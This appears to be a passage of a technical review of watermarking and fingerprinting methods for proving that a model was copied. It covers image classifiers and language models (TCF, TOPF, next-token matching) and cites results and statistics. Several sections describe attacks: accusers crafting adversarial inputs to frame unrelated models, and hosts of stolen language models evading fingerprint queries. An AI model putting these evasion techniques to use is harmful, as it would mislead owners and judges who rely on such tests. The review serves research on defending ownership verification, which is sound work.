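The table gives the scores of independent models on 100 dishonest inputs, averaged over five runs. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the accuser's model and the rival's had different architectures and no training images in common. The last two columns are for Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that identifies features of faces. Liu and colleagues knew nothing about its architecture or training data.

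| Scheme | Middle threshold, CIFAR-10 | Strict threshold, CIFAR-10 | Independent model, CIFAR-10 | Strict threshold, Amazon | Amazon's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% | 59.0% | 68.4% |
| EWE | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 2.0% | 68.0% |
| Blind watermark | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 45.0% | 68.0% |
| Conferrable examples | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% | 36.0% | 68.4% |
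| Dataset inference | 81.4% | 72.8% | 100% | 8.2% | 99.9% |

Dataset inference uses its own score, so its figures are not shares of matching labels. On CIFAR-10, independent models scored as high as 90%, above the copies, so the method's strict threshold is lower than its middle one.

Every false claim exceeded the middle threshold. On CIFAR-10, the strict threshold rejected the claims under the blind watermark and DAWN, but the DAWN claim succeeded when the rival had the same architecture or training data as the accuser. Three schemes have the same score in each test because the accuser could use the same images for all three. EWE and DAWN require particular wrong labels, which transfer less readily between CIFAR-10 models. These labels transferred better in a ten-class version of ImageNet, at 87.6% compared with 72.6%.

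The Amazon result is the most worrying because it concerns a real product, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. There were only two possible labels, so random guessing would match about half the time, and any threshold under 50% is too low for such a task. Still, the images made Amazon's model answer wrongly 68% of the time, which is well above guessing.

Cheating also takes little computing time. For CIFAR-10, training ten helper models and altering the images took a little over three hours on one graphics processor. Even an accuser's model with 75% accuracy was enough to beat the middle thresholds of all six schemes against a rival with 86.3%. The accuser does need data similar to the rival's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer.

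GanFinger's rule against dishonest owners would not help here, because these altered images do change the protected model's label.

### FIT-Print's fixed target

Shao and colleagues extended the attack to SAC, ModelDiff and Zest, which compare outputs in other ways. ModelDiff measures how much a model's output changes between two versions of an image, and Zest compares the parts of an image that influence each model. The researchers altered images to be unusually easy to classify, so that all models would respond in the same confident way.

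The results only partly support the conclusion that all three methods are vulnerable. For ModelDiff on dog photographs, the attack reduced the average distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. Zest's distance also fell, from 0.177 to 0.114, but stayed above the copies' average of 0.095. SAC's distance barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.078, and was already almost the same as the copies' 0.079 before the attack. The attack altered each image in a single simple step, so a more careful attack might be more effective.

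Shao and colleagues argue that these tests are open to false claims because they accept any behaviour that two models share. In FIT-Print, the suspect has to reproduce a particular pattern that the owner registered in advance. One version works as follows:

1. The owner chooses a target, such as a logo drawn on a grid of 16 by 16 black or white squares. This gives 256 bits, each +1 or −1.
2. For each bit, the owner takes an image and a slightly altered version of it, and calculates the cosine similarity between the model's outputs for the two. If it is at least 0.924, the bit is +1, and otherwise it is −1.
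3. The owner adjusts the alterations until the bits spell out the logo, both on the protected model and on several modified copies of it.
4. The owner registers the model, the images and the logo with a trusted third party, which adds a timestamp.
5. To test a suspect, the third party reads 256 bits from its outputs and counts how many differ from the logo. If at most 80 differ, it flags the suspect.

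The limit of 80 wrong bits comes from treating each bit as a fair coin toss. On average, 128 bits would then be wrong, and the chance of 80 or fewer being wrong would be less than one in a billion.

FIT-Print identified all 48 copies, including extracted copies and copies adapted to new tasks. It produced no false accusations in 144 comparisons, while IPGuard produced 44 in the same comparisons. When the accuser also used independent models to design the images, the error rates of other independent models barely changed and stayed above the limit.

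The method also worked when the suspect model returned only labels, though Shao and colleagues didn't test this on copies adapted to new tasks. In this version, each bit records whether the altered image keeps its label. Copies got 22.7% of the bits wrong on average and independent models got 36.9% wrong, with the limit between them at 31.6%. But 36.9% is only about 94 wrong bits, and coin tosses would get that few wrong less than once in 50,000 tries. Independent models' bits are therefore not random, and the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't describe the real risk of a false accusation.

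A dishonest owner could also accuse anyone by registering unaltered images with a target of 256 +1s. If an image is unaltered, every model gives the same output for both versions and so returns +1. This works for any target with 80 or fewer −1s. To prevent it, the registrar would have to require a balanced target or, better, supply a random one.

Even then, the accuser could look for alterations that make many models give the target label. Shao and colleagues expect this to be hard because adversarial examples aimed at a particular label transfer less well. But Liu and colleagues got such examples to transfer at least 69% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after training helper models for the rival's exact task. Shao and colleagues used helper models trained on ImageNet in general, rather than on flowers or dogs, so a better-prepared accuser might succeed. They acknowledge that they have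 no proof of resistance to such attacks and that the trusted registrar does not yet exist.

### Other remedies and what they cost

A trusted judge could make the inputs instead of the accuser. For fingerprints, the owner would register only the finished model, and the judge would run the published procedure if a dispute arose. The accuser could then no longer choose dishonest inputs, and the test need not miss more copies, as long as the judge builds the inputs as well as the owner would have. This could take a lot of computation for methods that need dozens of helper models. It also doesn't prevent honest errors, because a similar but unrelated model may match on the judge's inputs just as it would on the owner's.

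Watermarks are harder to handle this way, because the judge has to supply the triggers before the owner trains or fine-tunes the model, and most models will never be in a dispute. Liu and colleagues also considered a cryptographic proof that the owner followed the procedure, but for fingerprints the proof would have to cover the model's entire training, which they think would take far too much computation.

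The judge could instead check the accuser's inputs on a pool of independent models. Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting a claim if the test flags every model in the pool. This rule would rarely cause the judge to miss a real copy, but an accuser could defeat it by choosing inputs that flag most models but not all. Rejecting the claim if even one pool model is flagged would make cheating much harder, but would also reject some honest owners' claims. If an honest test has a 5% chance of flagging each model independently, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one in a pool of 20, and the judge would then reject the claim even if the suspect model was stolen.

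A public pool lets everyone check the judge's work, but it also lets the accuser design inputs to avoid matching the pool. A clean result on known models can then mislead, as it did with conferrable examples. A private pool is safer, though an accuser might learn about it by bringing many cases, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting or charging for disputes. The check also depends on timestamps, because without them an accuser could query the rival's finished model and make inputs that fool only that model.

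The main drawback of stricter thresholds is that they miss more copies. To reject the false claims against random-label watermarks on CIFAR-10, the judge would need a threshold above 94.3%, or above 99% if the rival had used the same training data. In earlier tests, fine-tuned copies with this kind of watermark matched on only about 60% of their triggers, so these thresholds would miss all of them. For conferrable examples, the strict threshold of 87% was too low to stop the false claims, but it would still miss many extracted models, whose matching rate averaged 85% in one earlier test.

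Companies can also protect themselves from false accusations with adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 test, this lowered an independent model's matching rate on the dishonest inputs from 94.3% to 32.5%. That would defeat the claim under most of the schemes, but it is still above the middle threshold of 29% for random labels. The model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and Liu and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Thieves can use the same training to hide extracted copies, so a judge can't treat it as a sign of guilt or innocence.

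## Does the test carry over to language models?

An owner can compute a matching rate for two language models too, with prompts as the inputs, but deciding what counts as a match is harder. An image classifier returns one label from a fixed list, whereas a language model writes text, and two replies can mean the same thing in different words. Unrelated language models also give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance, so the choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of inputs does with images.

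### What can serve as a label

The simplest solution is for the owner to ask the model multiple-choice questions and have it reply with A, B, C or D. A short program extracts the letter, so the model acts as a classifier with four labels. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* uses this approach.

Nikolić and colleagues compare the next token instead. They send each model an unfinished sentence, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and record the first token it adds. Among 57 small models that they treated as separately trained, the average pair agreed on 33% of prompts, even though a model usually chooses from tens of thousands of tokens.

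An owner can also search for a strange prompt that makes the protected model give a preset reply. With a method called TRAP, the owner looks for a string of characters that makes the model return a secret number, such as 6532. With another, ProFLingo, the owner looks for a string that makes the model answer an easy question wrongly, for example by claiming that the sun rises in the north.

Preset replies can be so specific to one model that they fail to identify models derived from it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* reports that no unrelated model returned any of the secret numbers that TRAP had prepared for Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, but 15 of the 16 models derived from Mistral-7B didn't return any either. TRAP was designed to identify one exact model, so it is better at detecting an unaltered copy than a fine-tuned one.

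### Sampling, system prompts and refusals

Most services draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The same model can therefore give different replies to the same prompt. If a model has a 99% chance of repeating each token of an earlier reply, it would repeat a 200-token reply exactly only about 13% of the time.

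The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, found that existing methods became less accurate as the temperature rose. They couldn't use TRAP on reasoning models, because its search for prompts failed.

Short answers vary less. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting*, the AUC for one protected model stayed above 0.91 at every temperature tested with one-letter answers. For next tokens, Nikolić and colleagues suggest sending each prompt repeatedly and taking the most common token. This recovers the model's most likely token but takes many more queries.

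A host can also add a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that the model reads before each user's message. If the prompt tells a stolen model to begin every reply with a greeting, its first token will no longer match the original's. A program that searches the reply for an answer letter can handle some of these changes, but not a refusal, which contains no answer. Refusals mainly cause the test to miss copies, because a copy has more matches to lose than an independent model.

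### How Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting works

Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting, or TCF, builds multiple-choice prompts that push the protected model towards an unlikely answer. It needs full access to the protected model but no other models. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Take a question from MMLU, a standard collection of exam-style questions, and calculate how likely the protected model is to answer A, B, C or D.
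2. Choose the least likely letter as the target. If even that letter is too likely, discard the question.
3. Search for 20 tokens of extra text that make the protected model choose the target. The search repeatedly swaps tokens and keeps the replacements that work best.
4. Stop as soon as the target is likely enough, then check that the model gives it reliably.
5. Save the prompt and keep the target letter private.

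For example, one question asks which type of mineral varies in colour. If the protected model answers B and gives D the lowest probability, the owner looks for text to add to the question that makes the model answer D. This text usually looks like gibberish. A copy should often answer D too, while an independent model is less likely to.

The owner measures the strength of this switch in log-odds. If the model chooses the target with probability *q*, its log-odds are *L* = ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is zero when *q* is 0.5. The margin of a prompt is

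Γ = min{*L* with the extra text, −*L* without it}.

A margin of 3 means that the target's probability was at most 0.047 before the owner added the text and at least 0.953 afterwards.

With a margin of Γ, a copy can change somewhat and remain likely to choose the target. If the thief's alterations lower the target's log-odds by at most *d*, the copy still chooses the target with probability at least σ(Γ − *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds into a probability. For a margin of 3 and a drop of 1, this bound is 0.88.

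Independent models have an upper limit. Suppose that, with the extra text, an independent model's log-odds for the target are at most *g* higher than the protected model's were without it. The independent model then chooses the target with probability at most σ(*g* − Γ). The guaranteed minimum for copies exceeds the maximum for independent models when

Γ > (*d* + *g*)/2.

In the main example, values of about 2.97 for *d* and 3.98 for *g* covered 90% of cases, so the margin had to exceed about 3.48. This requires the protected model to choose the target at least 97% of the time. The two groups can also separate at smaller margins, but this is not guaranteed.

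The owner stops the search early rather than maximising the margin, because the most strongly optimised prompts also moved independent models towards the target. IPGuard's inputs did the same when their lead *k* was too large.

### How the owner scores the answers

The owner sends 20 prompts, five from each of four subjects, and asks for one capital letter in each reply. A fixed program reads the replies and counts a reply as a failure if it finds no valid letter or can't determine which letter the model chose. The score is the number of target letters divided by 20.

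Counting refusals as mismatches prevents a few lucky answers from producing a high score. Suppose a suspect model refuses 15 prompts and gives the target letter on four of the other five. Its score is 0.20, but it would be 0.80 if the owner left out the refusals. But a thief can lower a copy's score by making it refuse prompts. The TCF experiments don't measure refusals separately.

TCF also requires the owner to fix the threshold before testing the suspect, preferably using unrelated models that play no part in the final test. This prevents the owner from choosing a threshold that gives the verdict they want. However, the paper gives no numerical threshold and reports the AUC instead.

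### TCF's results

The experiments covered four protected models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Other developers had made the derived models by fine-tuning or pruning a protected model, or by merging it with another model, which combines the weights of the two. The table gives the published scores of individual models, but the AUC also includes a few unrelated models without published scores.

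| Protected model | Its own score | Derived models | Independent models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.35–1.00 | 0.00–0.25 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 0.90 | 0.40–1.00 | 0.30–0.35 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.65 | 0.30–0.65 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 0.25–0.60 | 0.10–0.20 | 1.00 |

The average AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.913 for the best of three earlier methods. But the gaps between derived and independent models were very small. For Qwen3 Base, the lowest-scoring derived model gave the target letter on eight of 20 prompts, and the highest-scoring independent model did so on seven. For Mistral, the figures were five and four. If an independent model's true rate is 30%, it would give the target letter on at least eight of 20 new prompts about 23% of the time.

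No single threshold works for all four protected models. A threshold of 0.30 would clear every unrelated model in the Mistral test but flag all seven in the Qwen3 Base test. An owner therefore has to test unrelated models on each set of prompts. The experiments used only eight to 11 unrelated models per protected model. Even if the test clears nine independent models, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as 28%.

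The protected models' own scores are also surprisingly low. TCF recommends keeping only prompts on which the protected model gives the target at least 80% to 95% of the time, but Mistral gave the target on only 12 of 20 prompts. An exact copy of Mistral would presumably score about 0.60.

The score fell further in a test through OpenRouter, a commercial service that provides access to many companies' models. The protected model, Llama-3-8B Instruct, scored 0.294, while three unrelated models scored between 0 and 0.118. With 20 prompts, every score would be a multiple of 0.05, so this test evidently used fewer prompts or left some out. The AUC was 1.00, which here means only that the protected model outscored the three unrelated ones.

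TCF worked better against extraction than the earlier methods. The researchers trained a Llama-2 model on 2,472 of Mistral's answers to ordinary questions, and its agreement with Mistral rose from 49% to 68%. The AUC for this student rose from 0.31 to 0.88. The Mistral tests included eight unrelated models, so an AUC of 0.88 would mean that the student outscored seven of them. A threshold high enough to clear all eight would therefore have missed the student.

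### Comparing next tokens with control models

Nikolić and colleagues judge a suspect against unrelated control models instead of a fixed threshold. Let μ be the suspect's matching rate with its supposed parent and μᵢ its rate with control model *i*, both measured on *T* prompts. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives

*z* = (μ − μᵢ)/√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*),

where *p* is the average of the two rates. A large *z* means that the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. If the suspect matches the parent on 45% of 3,000 prompts and a control on 40%, *z* is about 3.9, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. With 300 prompts, the same rates give a *z* of about 1.2, which is weak evidence.

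The owner repeats this for every control and applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter limits when there are several comparisons. With nine controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/9, the next at most 0.05/8, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The suspect counts as derived only if all nine p-values meet their limits.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this on two collections of models from Hugging Face, one of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and one of models with fewer than 1 billion. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

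| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones. Using more prompts helped the test find derived models but made its positive results less reliable, because it also began to detect weaker similarities between models that were alike but not derived from one another.

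The high precision for the larger models is little evidence that the test avoids false accusations, because all 100 suspects in that collection were derived from one of the ten candidate parents. The test could go wrong only by naming the wrong parent. The collection of smaller models is a better guide because it included 148 models with no known parent, but Nikolić and colleagues sometimes had to infer a model's parent from its name, its description or the similarity of its weights.

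The test's precision depends heavily on the controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models included some specialised in subjects such as medicine and programming. A programming model may resemble another programming model more than any general one, so the controls need to include models of the same type.

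Better prompts can greatly reduce the number of queries the test needs. For each prompt, Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 candidates and kept the one on which the known models disagreed most. Average agreement between the small pre-trained models fell from 33% to 6%, and 500 queries then worked about as well as 3,000 had before.

### Independent language models share mistakes

With image classifiers, an owner can get stronger evidence by testing only the inputs that the protected model gets wrong. This works less well with language models, because different models often choose the same wrong answer.

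*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, averaged over every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. On Helm, which covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

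Suppose the protected model gets a Helm question wrong and an unrelated model has a 60% chance of getting it wrong. If their wrong answers match at the average rate, the unrelated model gives the same wrong answer 36% of the time. If its mistakes were random, it would do so only 20% of the time, so a threshold that assumes random mistakes would produce many false accusations.

More accurate models agree even more. The regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that two Helm models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will give the same answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Sharing a developer or architecture also raised agreement, but the effect of accuracy remained after the researchers accounted for both.

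Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using κₚ, a variant of Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency κ. When each model returns one answer, the formula is still (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), but *o* is now the share of questions on which both models give the same answer, so two different wrong answers don't count as agreement. The term *e* is the share of matching answers expected if the models' errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

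For two models with 70% accuracy on four-option questions, *e* is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3, or 0.52. If they give the same answer to 76% of the questions, κₚ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues can also calculate κₚ from the probabilities each model assigns to all the options.

The study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. κₚ was higher in the more accurate groups, and shared ownership can't explain this trend because the models in each pair came from different developers. The normal κₚ of unrelated models is therefore above zero and rises as models improve.

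Wrong answer keys may explain part of this, as wrong labels do with images. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They differed on about four of roughly 3,100 questions. Two openly related Llama models agreed less often, at 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. Similar training alone seems unlikely to explain the match, but a matching rate isn't enough to distinguish copying from a licence, a shared supplier or an error in the leaderboard's records.

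TCF partly avoids the problem of shared mistakes by choosing the answer that the protected model rates least likely. This is rarely the mistake that other models would make naturally. But the extra text can still push unrelated models towards the same letter.

### From matching text to comparing probabilities

Yang, Liang and colleagues replace matching with a measure of how likely the suspect's text is. Sampling changes the words a model writes, but the probabilities behind those words remain fairly stable. The owner can't see the suspect model's probabilities, so the method, called TOPF, uses other models to score its text:

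1. The owner sends the suspect about 20 ordinary prompts, such as mathematics or programming problems, and saves the replies.
2. The owner's model calculates the probability of each token in a reply, given the tokens before it. A few unrelated reference models do the same.
3. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a list of numbers that represents the suspect.
4. The owner flags the suspect if this list is close enough to the one for the protected model, both in itself and relative to the lists for the reference models.

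The test requires reference models because most good language models give fairly high probabilities to any fluent text. The suspect's words count as evidence only if the protected model predicts them in a way that the reference models don't.

Yang, Liang and colleagues tested stolen models with different system prompts, access to outside documents, fine-tuning, merging and lower numerical precision. The table shows the share of these models that TOPF and the best other query-only method each caught while falsely accusing at most 3% of unrelated models.

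| Protected model | Type | TOPF: AUC | TOPF: share caught | Best other method: share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 0.946 | 0.926 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 0.961 | 0.889 | 0.630 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoning | 0.987 | 0.902 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 0.822 | 0.542 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.507 |
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 0.985 | 0.867 | 0.693 |

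System prompts hardly affected the scores, which is a clear advantage over exact matching. Fine-tuning and merging lowered them more. On Llama-3.1, TRAP's preset replies worked better than TOPF, perhaps because standard models give more stable answers than reasoning models. The comparison did not include TCF.

Yang, Liang and colleagues also report results at a fixed threshold, which TCF does not. They set the threshold halfway between the average score of known derived models and that of known unrelated models, then tested it on other models. Between 82% and 96% of the verdicts were correct, depending on the protected model. They recommend using the score as supporting evidence rather than proof.

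### Deliberate attempts to defeat the test

Most of these results come from models whose developers weren't trying to hide anything. A thief who hosts a stolen model sees every query and controls every reply. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, took the role of such a host and tried to defeat ten published methods, including ProFLingo. Every fingerprint query failed for eight of the methods, and 94% and 65% failed for the other two. The models remained useful to ordinary customers.

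The methods failed because they relied on exact replies, unusual prompts or statistical patterns that a host could detect or disrupt. TCF was not among the ten, but its original prompts also contain unusual text. Its designers made versions that spread this text through the question. These prompts looked more natural and still separated derived models from independent ones.

In another test, a thief learns half of the prompts. Further training could stop a copy from giving the target letters on the leaked prompts, but it didn't reliably do so on the private ones. With the spread-out versions, copies still gave the target on at least 70% of the private prompts. An owner should therefore keep some prompts unused.

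Preset replies can disappear even when nobody is trying to remove them. Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, tested several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Compressing the model's weights to four bits each left 43% of ProFLingo's fingerprints working, and fine-tuning left between 0% and 48%. Their method, which hides a statistical pattern in otherwise normal replies, had 49% of its fingerprints working after the same compression and 31% to 67% after fine-tuning.

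### Comparing outputs in real disputes

Public scrutiny based on black-box fingerprinting, which compares models' outputs, eventually led a developer to withdraw the language model Llama3-V, according to Nasery and colleagues. They describe the model, released in 2024, as a derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 that didn't properly credit the original. They don't give a matching rate or compare the result with unrelated models, so the case is evidence that such comparisons can have consequences, but not that a particular score was reliable.

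As evidence of the Miqu leak, Nasery and colleagues cite confirmation that Miqu was an internal model shared privately with people who had early access. They do not cite a fingerprint test result.
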